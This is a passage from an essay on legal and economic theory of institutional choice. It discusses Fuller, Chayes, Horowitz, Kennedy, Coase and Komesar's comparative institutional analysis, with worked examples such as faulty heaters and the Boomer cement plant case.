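Fuller saw only two suitable methods for solving polycentric problems, direction by a manager and contract. The museums used a contract, and a football coach acts as a manager when he assigns eleven players to their positions. This is awkward for Hart and Sacks, because voting in a legislature is neither. On Fuller's view, a judge who refuses a polycentric problem has no assurance that legislators can solve it, unless they strike a bargain or give the job to an agency that can manage it.

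### A matter of degree

One objection is that nearly every case is polycentric to some extent. Fuller made this point himself with the example of a person who sues a railway after an accident at a crossing. The court finds the railway negligent for not building an underpass. If nothing distinguishes this crossing from the others on the line, the ruling implies that the railway should build underpasses at all of them. Accidents during the blasting might then kill more people than would have died if the railway had relied on warning signs. The ruling on one injury was therefore a poor solution to a wider problem of railway safety, and a simple suit between two parties could not bring out all the elements of that problem.

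Fuller answered that the distinction is one of degree, and that a problem is beyond the limits of adjudication when its polycentric elements predominate. He added that the limit depends partly on how judges treat precedent. Courts can handle a good deal of complexity over a series of cases if judges can reformulate earlier rulings as side effects appear, but they should take on less if judges follow the wording of those rulings strictly.

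This is a sensible answer, but a judge can't tell from it where to stop. It works best in extreme cases, since almost everyone would agree that a court should not set the price of aluminium. In less extreme cases, the judge has to rely on what the parties choose to show her to estimate how far the effects of her ruling will spread. A useful check suggested by Fuller's examples is to ask whether a slightly different order would affect different people. If so, the court has probably not heard from everyone it should.

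Cavanagh and Sarat (1980), in *Thinking About Courts*, objected that Fuller based his test on features of adjudication he called essential without saying where he got them, and that he introduced key claims with phrases like "now I submit that". They preferred to start from what American law requires of a fair trial: an impartial judge, a meaningful chance to be heard, and a decision that applies legal rules to the facts presented. Their approach has a firmer basis but leads to similar limits. For example, a judge who must stay impartial cannot investigate the other crossings on the line.

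### Judges who ran institutions

By the 1970s, federal judges were handling problems that Fuller's test would have kept out of their courts. They supervised school desegregation and set conditions for prisons and mental hospitals. *The Role of the Judge in Public Law Litigation* (Chayes, 1976) argued that this was a new kind of lawsuit and that the traditional idea of a trial had become a misleading guide to it. Chayes contrasted the two roughly as follows.

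| | Traditional lawsuit | Public law litigation |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | Two opposed sides | Many, and they may change during the case |
| Facts | What happened | What is likely to happen |
| Remedy | Compensation for the harm done | A programme for the future, often negotiated |
| After judgment | The court's work is over | The court stays involved |
| The judge | A neutral umpire | An active organiser |
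| Subject | Private rights | The operation of public policy |

Chayes admitted that the traditional column was exaggerated and that judges had never fully conformed to it. Courts had also acted as managers earlier, when federal judges reorganised more than 1,000 railroads between 1870 and 1933.

The central feature of the new lawsuit was the decree, an order that sets out how an institution must behave from now on. Telling a hospital superintendent to "cease to deny" treatment is no use, because somebody has to work out what treatment requires. Chayes thought judges usually got the parties to do much of this work. A judge asks one side for a draft decree, and that side consults its opponents because it knows they will object to anything they dislike. Both sides have reason to compromise, since the judge may settle any remaining disagreement in a way that suits neither.

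In Louisville, a judge drafted the desegregation decree in a working conference with school officials and the plaintiffs' lawyer, without formal hearings. In Atlanta, the court required the parties to take disagreements about the plan to a biracial committee before bringing them to the judge. Chayes concluded that the trial judge had become a "policy planner and manager".

Negotiation and management are close to the two methods that Fuller recommended for polycentric problems. Chayes's account therefore shows that a court can use procedures other than adjudication. This does not refute Fuller, whose limits apply to adjudication as a procedure. But a judge who bargains with the parties is no longer simply weighing their arguments, and Chayes acknowledged that this puts the judge's disinterestedness in doubt.

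Courts also have difficulty knowing who speaks for the people affected. In Norwalk, Connecticut, the court treated Black and Puerto Rican parents as a single group, but they disagreed about a plan that bused only minority pupils. Employees fighting budget cuts began the lawsuit that led to the restructuring of Alabama's mental hospitals. In both cases, the court could easily have mistaken the views of the people in front of it for those of everyone affected.

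Chayes tentatively concluded that the new role was workable, and that it was inevitable if courts were to do justice in a heavily regulated society. He acknowledged that his evidence was little more than impressionistic. As a crude measure of the growth in public law cases, he noted that cases under federal law or involving the United States rose from 53% of federal trial court filings in 1940 to 72% in 1974. These figures don't measure how well the courts' decrees worked.

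### Four decisions that went wrong

In *The Courts and Social Policy* (1977), Horowitz argued that the features that help courts settle particular disputes make them bad at solving general social problems. Courts think in terms of rights and remedies, deal with problems piecemeal and have to wait for someone to sue. They are also poorly equipped to learn how people generally behave, and have no regular way to review a policy once it is running. Horowitz tested this argument against the results of four decisions. Howard's 1978 review of the book traces much of Horowitz's approach to Fuller.

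In Philadelphia, a residents' council sued over the meaning of "citizen participation" in Model Cities, a federal programme for poor urban areas. The federal appeal court ruled strongly in favour of participation. But judges are used to reviewing decisions that officials have already made, and this programme kept developing while the case moved between higher and lower courts. According to Howard's summary, street demonstrations eventually settled how much say the residents had.

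*Hobson v. Hansen* concerned racial inequality in the public schools of Washington, D.C. The court gradually narrowed its remedy from all educational resources to equal spending per pupil on teachers' salaries. No social science evidence had confirmed that higher spending on teachers improved pupils' performance. School officials complied mainly by transferring teachers of special subjects between schools. These transfers required central control, which conflicted with the aim of giving schools more autonomy.

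The other two decisions came from the Supreme Court and concerned criminal procedure, which judges might be expected to understand. *In re Gault* (1967) gave children in juvenile court some of the protections of a trial, including the right to a lawyer. Horowitz thought there was little evidence for the premise that informal hearings made it harder to rehabilitate young offenders. Lawyers appeared less often than the Court expected, and those who did appear did not adapt well to the adversarial role. Juvenile courts moved towards plea bargaining, in which the two sides negotiate guilt and punishment, rather than towards the contested trials the justices had in mind.

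*Mapp v. Ohio* (1961) required state courts to exclude evidence that the police had obtained through an illegal search. Horowitz found that compliance was patchy, that courts excluded relatively little evidence, and that the main effect was to change what each side could bargain with before trial. In his view, the justices had assumed that police forces and lower courts across the country were much more alike than they were.

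These case studies are good evidence that judges can misunderstand the systems they try to change, but weaker evidence of how often this happens. Stephen Wasby, in his part of Wasby and Johnson's *Book Reviews* (1978), pointed out that only one of the four was a trial court ruling and that none came from a state court. Horowitz had said that frequency was not at issue but that his cases were not aberrations, and Wasby asked how he could know that without studying frequency. Howard complained that Horowitz had left out successes such as the abortion rulings, which Howard credited with a quick fall in deaths during pregnancy.

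The more serious complaint was that Horowitz did not examine legislatures or agencies in the same way. He compared the branches briefly, for example on their staff and their ability to oversee results, and conceded that relative capacity mattered. But as Howard noted, research on organisations had found similar gaps between goals and performance everywhere. Legislators also rely on doubtful premises, and officials find ways around the rules legislators make too. To show that courts were the problem in *Gault*, Horowitz would have needed to check whether lawyers behaved any differently in a state whose legislature had reformed the juvenile courts itself.

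Horowitz's criticism of *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) raises the related question of how often legislatures correct courts. In *Griggs*, the Supreme Court ruled against employment tests that had discriminatory effects and were unrelated to the job. Horowitz thought the ruling departed from what Congress had enacted. Wasby replied that Congress had done nothing to overturn it, although one scholar had counted 50 occasions between 1944 and 1960 when Congress reversed the Court. That is about three a year, enough to show that Congress does correct the Court. But leaving a ruling alone does not prove that Congress agreed with it, since a bill to overturn it can fail for many reasons.

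Telling courts to do less would also help some people more than others. Wasby argued that a business trying to escape a regulation only needs a judge to stop the government, while people whom officials have neglected need a judge to make the government act. If courts may only forbid government action, they cannot help the neglected group. Brandeis's restraint would have favoured INS in much the same way.

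Cavanagh and Sarat were more optimistic about the courts than Horowitz. They accused him of building a theory from a handful of "worst" cases, and argued that judges adapt their procedures to new kinds of dispute. They also cited a 1978 government brief reporting that about 200 school districts, with more than five million pupils, were operating under court-ordered desegregation plans. That is evidence that violent resistance like South Boston's was not the norm, but not much evidence about whether the plans gave children a better education, the kind of result Horowitz had asked about.

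### When the judge expects the legislature to get it wrong

Even with good evidence about what courts do badly, a judge might still expect the legislature to do worse in a particular case. Kennedy had examined this problem in his 1970 paper. He boiled Hart and Sacks's advice to judges down to three instructions:

1. Reach the answer you think is right, meaning the one that best satisfies valid human wants.
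2. Work out which questions reasoned elaboration can answer.
3. Decide those questions and refer the rest to other institutions.

Kennedy asked whether a judge can always follow both the first and the third. He did not give his test case a subject, but a lawsuit over staffing in a state hospital would fit. The judge might be certain both that the legislature should decide the number of nurses and that it will leave the wards dangerously understaffed.

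She knows that deciding the question herself has drawbacks, so she tries to weigh them against the harm to present and future patients if she does nothing. She considers the risk that other judges will misuse her example and the damage to the courts' standing. She also allows for the chance that legislators will overrule her, and for the effects, good or bad, on how they do their own work. She concludes that intervening would do more good than harm. The first instruction now requires her to decide the case, but the third forbids it.

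One could deny that the conflict ever arises by claiming that each institution always does its own job as well as anyone could, so the judge must have miscalculated. Kennedy thought this was logically sound but trivial, because nobody, including Hart and Sacks, believed it.

A better reply comes from what he called restricted utilitarianism, now usually known as rule utilitarianism. On this view, people sometimes do more good overall by following a rule than by working out the best action each time, and specialisation may be such a rule. The judge should refer the staffing question even if these patients suffer as a result, because courts and legislatures that stick to their own work will get better results over the long run than those that make exceptions whenever they feel sure.

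Kennedy answered that this only moves the calculation to the choice of rule. If specialisation is justified by its results, a version with a well-chosen exception might have better results. The judge could adopt an exception for cases where the legislature is plainly neglecting people in state custody, and decide the hospital case under the improved rule. Since she can nearly always draft an exception, the rule hardly ever forces her to accept the worse outcome. Replying that only the legislature may change the rule assumes she already has a reason to obey the division of work she is questioning.

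This is a good objection to an absolute rule, but it makes exceptions look easier to justify than they are. Judges who are wrongly certain will use the exception too. Suppose judges intervene in 100 such cases and are right in 70. If a mistaken intervention does as much harm as a correct one does good, the exception is worth having. If a mistake does three times as much harm, the exception produces 70 units of good and 90 of harm, and judges would do better without it. Kennedy's judge considered how others might misuse her decision, so Kennedy's method can account for this. But whether to allow the exception then depends on how often judges are wrong when they feel sure, and neither Kennedy nor Hart and Sacks had evidence on that.

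Kennedy also borrowed an idea from economics, the problem of the second best. If only one part of a system falls short of the ideal, it makes sense to correct it, but if two parts fall short and only one can be corrected, correcting it may make things worse. Hart and Sacks had described how a court should behave alongside a legislature that does its job. Where a legislature ignores some of its citizens, as Southern legislatures did when Hart and Sacks were writing, their advice may not be the best available.

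### When the judge cannot find the line

Kennedy argued that even a judge who fully accepts the division of work often can't tell which side of the line her case is on. The subject of the dispute doesn't settle it, because courts make policy in ordinary cases too. By Hart and Sacks's account, it depends on whether she can reach her answer through reasoned elaboration, so the line is only as clear as that method.

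He tested the method on Hart and Sacks's own example of the murdering heir. If the point of denying the heir the estate is to discourage murder, there is very little evidence that it would, while the will is solid evidence of what the dead person wanted. If the real reason is that rewarding a murderer is shocking, the judge has to decide how much morality to read into a statute, and people disagree about that on ideological grounds.

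The difficulty grows when legal principles rest on different views of what law is for. Under one principle, people should pay damages when they are at fault, while under another, damages should fall wherever they will best prevent accidents. A judge can't weigh these against each other without choosing between the views behind them, and Hart and Sacks had left that choice to legislators. Fuller's test would not identify such a case as unsuited to courts, because a claim by one injured person against one driver may have few linked parts.

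Kennedy noticed that Hart and Sacks argued in opposite ways depending on whether they liked a proposed change in the law. When they opposed it, they stressed that courts lack information and that legislatures exist to make such choices. When they favoured it, they relied on the accumulated wisdom of the common law and argued that the legislature might never act. Their theory allowed both arguments, so it could not explain why they chose one over the other. Kennedy did not try to measure how often the theory supports either side, and in many routine disputes it may not. But judges probably need guidance about their role most in contested cases.

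In *Legal Indeterminacy and Institutional Design*, Dorf (2003) accepted that the law often gives no definite answer. He proposed designing institutions that would leave fewer questions open, rather than looking for a better theory of judging. He thought Hart and Sacks were wrong to allocate decisions among a "fixed menu of institutions", each with settled aims and methods. In their scheme, courts gave reasons, legislatures voted and agencies applied their expertise, and nobody expected any of them to change.

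Dorf's model was the problem-solving court, which he described as closer to a decentralised agency than to an ordinary court. Suppose a legislature asks such a court to deal with nonviolent crime. The court finds it cannot make progress without tackling drug addiction, which was not part of its instructions. The legislature responds by redefining the problem, the court tries again, and what it learns leads to further changes. On this approach, a judge who meets a gap in the law has options besides deferring to the legislature or taking over its work. When the law is unclear, higher courts can help by prompting people to work out locally what a legal standard should require.

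This reasonably answers the part of Kennedy's objection about missing information. A court that follows offenders through treatment can learn things that Shaw could not have learned from a dispute over two parcels. The answer is weaker for conflicts of principle, since knowing that treatment works does not tell a judge how much punishment an offender deserves. Hart and Sacks's worry about control also returns, because other judges have no professional standard for assessing her choice of treatment programme. Someone would have to compare her results with those of a probation service or a health agency dealing with the same offenders to know whether she should be making that choice at all.

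## 1960–2013: comparing imperfect institutions

Horowitz did not examine legislatures or agencies as closely as courts. Economists had warned each other about this kind of omission since the 1960s, mostly in arguments over markets and governments. Neil Komesar, a law professor at the University of Wisconsin, extended their warning to courts and tried to explain why each institution fails when it does.

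### Market, firm or government

In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase considered a rancher whose cattle stray and damage a neighbouring farmer's crops. Suppose one more steer would earn the rancher $30 and destroy $50 worth of crops. If the law makes him pay for the damage, he won't keep the steer. If it doesn't, the farmer can offer him $40 to give it up, which leaves each of them $10 better off. So if bargaining costs nothing, the herd is the same size under either law, though the farmer is poorer when the rancher doesn't have to pay for the damage.

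In reality, people have to find each other, agree on terms and check that the other side keeps to them. Economists call the expense of doing this transaction costs. If a deal over the steer costs $25 to make and would gain only $20, the steer stays unless the law makes the rancher pay. Cole (2013) points out in *The Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis* that Coase, though famous for the case without transaction costs, was really concerned with the world that has them.

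A single firm could avoid the bargaining by owning both the ranch and the farm, since its owner would count both the beef and the crops and could give orders. That is practical for two neighbours but hardly for smoke that drifts over thousands of homes. In that case the government can impose a rule, but its officials may know little about the businesses involved, they face political pressure, and no competitor will replace them if they do badly. Coase added that it is sometimes best to do nothing, when every remedy would cost more than the harm.

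Coase thought economists should study how each social arrangement works in practice. In a 1964 comment that Cole quotes, he wrote that they would make little progress until they realised they were "choosing between social arrangements which are all more or less failures". Cole credits him with the first useful measure for such comparisons, the cost of transacting under each arrangement. This measure is hard to apply because nobody records the bargains that people never made.

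### The nirvana approach

The economist Harold Demsetz named the error in *Information and Efficiency* (1969), a reply to Kenneth Arrow. Arrow had argued that private companies would invest too little in research because it is risky and because, once a discovery is made, it would be best to let everyone use it for free, which leaves the discoverer with little reward. He concluded that, ideally, the government or some other body that does not depend on profit would pay for research.

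Demsetz called Arrow's approach a "nirvana approach" because it compares an existing arrangement with an ideal and treats any shortfall as a reason for change. He argued that Arrow should have compared companies that invest too little with an actual public agency, which would also have to guess which projects will succeed and would be under scrutiny from politicians. Demsetz also objected to treating people's dislike of risk as a defect of the market, since a government would have to deal with the same people.

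According to Cole, Demsetz had himself made much the same mistake two years earlier in *Toward a Theory of Property Rights* (1967), which tried to explain why private ownership tends to replace common ownership. One of his examples was a Canadian indigenous people who hunted for furs on shared land. Demsetz assumed that they could limit the hunting only if every hunter agreed, so any one of them could hold out for a better deal. This made private ownership look cheaper. Cole objects that Demsetz examined the cost of regulating shared land at length but did not try to estimate the cost of dividing it up. This is a serious gap, since hunters who cannot agree on a quota may not agree on how to divide the land either. Cole claims only that Demsetz's analysis was too thin to support his conclusion about private property, not that the conclusion was wrong.

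Shared land can be easy to regulate. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described the Swiss village of Törbel. A rule dating from 1517 forbade villagers to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter, and neighbours could enforce it by counting cows.

### Komesar's method

Komesar used the term "single-institution analysis" for the general form of this error, which is to show that one institution does badly and infer, without comparing the two, that another would do better. Brandeis's argument for leaving news to Congress comes close to this. Cole describes the resulting cycle, in which market failures lead to government programmes, the failures of those programmes lead to calls for markets, and nobody ever compares the two.

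The alternative is comparative institutional analysis, which means choosing among real, imperfect decision-makers by comparing how each would handle the same question. Komesar's *In Search of a General Approach to Legal Analysis* (1981) proposed that every legal decision involves such a choice, whether or not the judge notices. He applied the idea to constitutional law in the article *Taking Institutions Seriously* (1984) and developed it into a general method in the books *Imperfect Alternatives* (1994) and *Law's Limits* (2001).

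Komesar's argument begins with the point that people who share a goal can still disagree about which legal rules to adopt. Two people may agree that the law should make household products as safe as is worth the cost. One would leave safety to buyers, who can pay more for safer products. The other would have a legislature set standards, or let juries award damages. To choose between these rules, they need to know how well buyers, legislators and juries would each pursue the goal.

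Hart and Sacks had answered such questions mainly by looking at the skills and controls that suit each institution's task. Komesar looked instead at who takes part: buyers and sellers in a market, voters and lobbyists in politics, and the parties and their lawyers in a lawsuit. In each case, the outcome reflects the interests of those who take part. *Comparative Institutional Analysis and a New Legal Realism* (Shaffer, 2013) quotes Komesar's statement that "law is a function of participation".

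Whether people take part depends on what they stand to gain or lose, and on what taking part would cost them. Participation costs include learning that one has a stake at all, organising with others and making oneself heard, and they differ between institutions. Voting takes an hour, while a lawsuit may take years. The method then comes down to these steps:

1. State the goal.
2. List the institutions that could pursue it.
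3. Find out who would gain or lose, how much each person has at stake, and how evenly the stakes are spread.
4. Estimate what it would cost each group to take part in each institution.
5. Work out whose interests each institution would neglect, and choose the one that would come closest to the goal.

In politics, this produces two opposite kinds of failure. Minoritarian bias is the power of a few people with a lot at stake over many people with little. A sugar grower knows what an import quota is worth to him, while a shopper who pays a few extra dollars a year for sugar has probably never heard of it. Majoritarian bias is the power of the many over the few. It appears when an issue is simple enough for ordinary voters to follow, so the number of people on each side matters more than how much each person has at stake. Shaffer's example is American security policy after the attacks of 11 September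 2001, when the majority had good reason to want more protection but the new measures affected minorities most severely.

Who takes part depends on how stakes vary within a group as well as on the average stake. In a large group, a member with far more to lose than the rest may find it worthwhile to fight alone, and the others benefit. For example, a supermarket chain may fight the sugar quota even if no shopper does.

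### What is special about courts

Courts are harder to enter than markets or legislatures. A person can usefully spend ten dollars on a product or a campaign, but not on a lawsuit, which requires a recognised legal claim, a lawyer and evidence. People with small stakes therefore rarely appear in court unless someone combines their claims. Those who do appear have an advantage they lack elsewhere, because the judge must hear the weaker side as well as the stronger.

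Judges are also more independent than legislators. American federal judges hold office for life, and Congress cannot cut their pay, so an industry has fewer ways to reward or threaten them. This independence protects unpopular people and arguments, but it also gives judges less reason to find out what the public wants. Many American states elect their judges, however, so not all judges are equally independent.

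In *Law's Limits*, Komesar stressed scale most. Courts are tiny compared with the markets and governments whose work people want them to correct, and they are hard to enlarge. A legislature can create more trial judges, but they will issue more conflicting rulings, which a single supreme court has to reconcile. A legal right is worth little if judges have no time to enforce it. On this view, Shaw's warehouse rule had the merit that a clerk could apply it without going to court.

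### Why institutions fail together

Komesar argued that all the institutions, including markets and courts, tend to get worse at the same time and for the same reasons, as more people are affected and the issue becomes more complex. Courts may therefore work badly in the same cases where markets do.

Suppose a factory needs the consent of every neighbour to expand, and each neighbour independently has a 99% chance of agreeing. The chance that all of them agree is about 98% with two neighbours, 37% with 100, and below 1% with 500. So bargaining breaks down as the number of neighbours grows. A court will have trouble too, because it has to hear evidence on 500 different losses, and many of the 500 won't think it worth suing. In politics, each of the 500 has less reason to act, since each can hope that the others will.

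Complexity has a similar effect by making it harder to learn what is at stake. Buyers can avoid a ladder with a broken rung, a jury can see why someone fell off it, and voters can understand a rule against selling it. If a chemical in the ladder's paint slightly raises the risk of cancer thirty years later, all three will struggle to assess the danger.

The worst market failures are poor evidence for government action or lawsuits. They tend to occur where many people are involved and the facts are obscure, and legislatures and courts also do worst under those conditions. However, the institutions do not all get worse at the same rate, so comparing them is still useful.

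### The faulty heaters

An invented example shows how the comparison works. Ten manufacturers have each sold 100,000 electric heaters with a faulty switch, and a million households own one each. Replacing a switch costs $100, so a rule requiring the makers to repair every heater would cost each of them $10 million, or $100 million altogether. If nobody repairs the heaters, they will cause 200 house fires, each doing $1 million in damage. The rule would therefore prevent $200 million in damage, an average of $200 per household, and is clearly worth having. But it would cost a household $300, mostly in time, to learn about the risk and organise with others.

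In the **market**, an owner who knew about the switch would gladly pay $100 for a repair that saves her $200 on average. She doesn't need to organise anyone, so only part of the $300 matters. But if learning about the risk costs her even $150, she would spend $250 to save $200, so she is better off not looking into it. The market works only if someone can bring the cost of learning below $100. A magazine that tests heaters might do so for a dollar or two per reader, though it will have trouble covering its costs if readers share the results with their friends.

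In the **legislature**, each of the ten manufacturers knows it has $10 million to protect. Together they could spend $5 million on lobbyists, a twentieth of what the rule would cost them. A household would have to spend $300 to gain $200, so it would stay out even if it were sure of changing the result. Most households would stay out even if taking part cost only $20, because they can't be sure of changing the result and would get the free repair if the bill passed, whether or not they had campaigned for it. Legislators hear from the manufacturers and the bill dies, an example of minoritarian bias.

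Now suppose a fire kills a family and every newspaper reports it. A million households learn about the switch without any effort, and they are angry. Legislators might then compete to look tough and require the makers to replace each heater with a new model, at $400 apiece. That would cost $400 million to prevent $200 million in damage. The same legislature would now produce majoritarian bias, because publicity made it easier for households to take part.

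A **court** has little to offer a household with $200 at stake, but after the fires, each of the 200 households that lost $1 million can sue without organising anyone. If all of them sued and won, the makers would owe $200 million, so they would rather spend $100 million on repairs beforehand. If fewer than half of the victims won, the makers would save money by leaving the switches alone and paying the damages. A class action, in which one lawyer sues on behalf of all million households, could overcome the problem of small stakes, because the lawyer would do the learning and organising in return for a share of the winnings. But the lawyer might accept a low settlement in return for a generous fee.

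So in this example the courts do best if more than half of the victims recover their losses, and otherwise the answer depends on how much publicity the switch attracts. The proportion who recover can be low. The Harvard Medical Practice Study, which compared New York hospital records from 1984 with malpractice claims, estimated that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence filed a claim. Medical mistakes are harder to recognise than house fires, but the figure is a reason not to assume that people with a good case will sue.

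### Boomer and the cement plant

Near the start of *Imperfect Alternatives*, Komesar analyses *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement Co.* (1970), a pollution case. Neighbours of the company's large cement plant near Albany, New York, sued over its dirt, smoke and vibration. The trial judge agreed that the plant was a nuisance but refused to stop it. The company had invested more than $45 million and employed over 300 people, while the judge put the permanent damage to the neighbours' property at $185,000. New York's established rule would have given the neighbours an injunction anyway, because their losses were substantial. The state's highest court departed from that rule and granted an injunction that would end once the company had paid permanent damages.

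If everyone agrees that the goal is to get the most value out of the land and the plant, the figures suggest keeping the plant open. But several remedies would keep it open, and choosing among them largely means choosing who puts a price on the harm.

An ordinary injunction would have left the price to the market. The company would have had to buy the neighbours' consent, and there was plenty of room for a deal between $185,000 and the value of the plant. With only a few neighbours, a deal was likely. But any one of them could have kept the plant shut, so each had a reason to hold out for more. Damages left the price to the court. This prevented holdouts, but judges value a house at its market price, which is often less than it is worth to an owner who isn't selling. Refusing any remedy would have left the neighbours to pay the company to pollute less, or to seek help from the legislature.

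Judge Francis Bergan, writing for the majority, thought that cleaning up a whole region's air was a job for government, beyond what a private lawsuit could do. He also rejected a proposal to give the company 18 months to find a solution, because the pace of research depended on the entire cement industry. Judge Matthew Jasen argued in dissent that the majority was in effect licensing a continuing wrong, and that the company would have no reason to reduce its pollution once it had paid damages.

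Applying Komesar's method means also considering people neither judge heard from. The $185,000 covered only the land of the neighbours who sued. If another 20,000 residents each lost $50 a year through dirt and bad air, they would lose $1 million a year in total, but none of them would have sued over $50. The $45 million on the other side of the comparison is also doubtful, because it is what the company had already spent, which is a poor guide to the cost of installing better filters.

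Those residents had a better chance in politics than a simple theory of minoritarian bias would predict. In December 1970, nine months after the decision, Congress passed major amendments to the Clean Air Act, following a year of intense public concern about pollution. Publicity had made it easier to take part, as in the heater example. The statute did not help neighbours whose houses had already lost much of their value, but a court could compensate them. On Komesar's terms, Bergan's division of the work was therefore defensible, with the court compensating a few people for large losses and leaving many small losses to the legislature. Its weakness, as Jasen pointed out, was that until regulators acted, the company could keep polluting the land it had paid damages for without paying more.

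### When politics fails, should judges step in?

Constitutional lawyers often justify the powers of courts by pointing to the failures of politics. In *Democracy and Distrust* (1980), John Hart Ely argued that American judges should mostly leave policy to elected officials but step in when the democratic process breaks down. In his view, it breaks down when officials keep their opponents from voting or when a majority treats a minority with prejudice.

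Komesar replied that Ely had a theory of when legislatures fail but not of when courts do better. Every legislature fails to some extent. Lobbying constantly tilts taxes, subsidies and licences in favour of the few, so if political failure were enough to justify intervention, judges would have to review much of what legislatures do. Courts don't have time for that, so Ely needed a way to decide which failures they should review. Courts may also fail the same people legislatures do, because a group too poor and scattered to lobby will often be too poor and scattered to sue.

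The charge of single-institution analysis is somewhat unfair to Ely, who did compare judges with elected officials. He argued that judges, as political outsiders with no seats to lose, can assess election rules more fairly than the people who won under them. This argument relies on the same independence that Komesar attributes to courts, and it supports judicial intervention in voting disputes better than intervention in general. It does not answer the question of scale, so Komesar's criticism stands on that point.

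Komesar made a similar argument about property in *Law's Limits*. The American Constitution requires the government to pay when it takes private property, and the law professor Richard Epstein wanted judges to apply this duty to most regulations that make land less valuable. Cole sets out Komesar's two objections. First, Epstein worried about majorities exploiting owners, but most such regulation probably results from pressure by small groups. Compensation is a poor remedy for that, because taxpayers pay it while the group keeps the benefit of the regulation and can seek more. Second, Epstein's rule would produce far more claims than judges could hear. Komesar thought hearing them would require a "judiciary so massive that it would alter the basic character" of the courts.

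Komesar concluded that most property owners might be better off living with the failures of legislatures. Cole agrees and cites his own study in support, but the conclusion depends on a guess about how many claims people would bring. If Epstein's rule were clear enough, governments might pay or back down without a lawsuit, just as people settle most disputes without a judge in Hart and Sacks's pyramid. Komesar would need evidence that the rule would stay unclear in practice.

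### Too coarse, too narrow or too open

"Market, politics, courts" is a short list for a society with thousands of institutions, and Brescia (2018), in *Understanding Institutions*, complains that it treats each of the three as a single thing. His example is *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), in which the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency had the power to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. Describing the case as a contest between courts and politics leaves out most of what happened. Some states sued a federal agency, while others took the agency's side. Massachusetts appeared both as a government and as the owner of a coastline that rising seas would damage. The agency had reversed its position on its own powers within a few years. Brescia draws seven further dimensions from the case, including differences between levels of government, the several roles one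 institution can play, institutions' dependence on each other, and change over time.

In a passage Cole quotes, Komesar says there is "no magic" about his categories and calls them a compromise between breadth and a focus on law. By 2001 he had added communities to the list, which makes room for places like Törbel. Cole still finds him inconsistent, because he treats companies and trade unions as participants although he admits they could also count as institutions. Coase had treated the firm as one of the main alternatives to the market. Whether the classification matters depends on the question. Ten heater makers are participants in a dispute about safety rules, but someone deciding whether they should merge would have to treat the firm as an institution. Brescia's seven dimensions give a fuller picture but take more work, and a judge who has to rule within days can't investigate them all.

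Shaffer, who admires the method and uses it in his own work on international trade, reports that some critics find it too narrow because it explains behaviour by costs and benefits and neglects the habits of institutions. For example, officials trained as engineers may handle a safety problem differently from officials trained as economists, even if the same lobbyists visit both. He also notes that the method does not explicitly address the central role of agencies, and that it can seem static. When one institution gains power, the others react, and the people who carry out a law may undo what its drafters intended.

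Other critics find the method too open, and Shaffer's own field provides an example. Economists usually blame tariffs on minoritarian bias, since a few producers gain at the expense of many consumers. But free trade can also put a few thousand people out of work so that millions can buy slightly cheaper goods, which looks like majoritarian bias. Both descriptions fit the same tariff. Komesar says his method does not depend on any particular goal, but it is hard to call a result biased without some view of how much each group's losses should count. Adding up dollars, which settled the heater example, is one such view. Someone who gives more weight to a lost job than to an equal sum in lower prices would reach a different verdict on the tariff.

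The explanation is also circular, because participation and institutions shape each other. A legislature that abolishes class actions, for example, changes who can afford to sue, and it may have done so because businesses lobbied for the change. Shaffer concludes that Komesar offers a framework for analysis rather than a testable model. That concession matters because a framework that can accommodate every outcome is hard to prove wrong.

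Shaffer's main claim is that the method is "empty" unless someone studies how actual institutions work in a particular setting. He also thinks such studies have no practical use without a framework to organise their findings. The heater example supports the first claim, because the method shows that the answer depends on whether more than half of the victims recover, but someone still has to count them. The second claim is exaggerated. A study showing that few injured patients sue is useful to a hospital regulator even without Komesar's framework, although she would need to compare lawsuits with the alternatives before deciding whether to rely on them. Adrian Vermeule, a legal scholar who also starts from the limits of institutions, doubted that judges could get the evidence at all and looked for a way to choose without it.

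### What the method recommends in practice

Komesar, Poiares Maduro and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding Global Governance*, applied the method to problems that cross borders, such as trade and climate change. On Komesar's account these are among the hardest problems, because they affect billions of people, few of whom understand the details. States make decisions that harm people in other states, who have no vote there, which is the usual argument for international bodies. But very few individuals or groups can make themselves heard in an international body. Komesar and Maduro conclude that states are generally still the best political structure for global governance, because people can participate more adequately through their own governments than through any alternative. They allow for exceptions and think the European Union is probably one.

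The conclusion is plausible for citizens of democracies, but much less so for people whose government does not let them participate at all. Komesar and Maduro's own criterion would count against relying on such a state to represent them. The two authors qualify their result, and present their book more as a route to answers than as a set of answers.

Narrower questions have produced more definite advice. In the Wisconsin Law Review's *Thirty Years of Comparative Institutional Analysis* (2013), a collection of essays in Komesar's honour, Peter Swire applied the method to four problems of information policy and reached a different conclusion on each. He judged that national regulation of medical privacy had been right despite its many flaws. Federal incentives of $19 billion had apparently helped doctors and hospitals switch to electronic records, which they had struggled to do alone because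 so many of them had to coordinate. On internet privacy, he thought self-regulation backed by a federal agency that enforced companies' promises was quite possibly the best choice in the late 1990s, but that legislation looked better by 2013. On cybersecurity, he expected legislation to bring no real increase in security and said he had no convincing strategy. He thought courts were reasonably good at deciding whether someone had broken a rule in the past, but much less effective at guiding the design of fast-changing technical systems.

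Swire recommended different institutions in different cases, which counts in the method's favour, because people with a general faith in markets or governments tend to recommend the same one every time. But these are still one expert's judgments, and another expert could fill in the same steps differently.

Andrew Coan took a bigger risk in the same collection by using the limited capacity of courts to make a prediction. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the Supreme Court had ruled that Congress could not make states expand Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, by threatening to take away all their Medicaid money. Coan predicted that this limit would be short-lived. Federal grants come with a vast number of conditions, and if states could challenge them all under a vague test, judges would have more cases than they could handle. The ruling was still good law in 2025, which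 counts against his prediction. But the Court had not by then struck down another grant condition on the same ground, and so had avoided the volume of cases that Coan thought it could not handle.

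## 1998–2007: Vermeule on what judges can and cannot do

Coan's prediction depended on how many cases judges can hear. Adrian Vermeule, who taught law at the University of Chicago when he began this work, was more interested in how well they decide the cases they do hear. He asked how judges should read statutes, given that they have little time and information, make mistakes and disagree about method.

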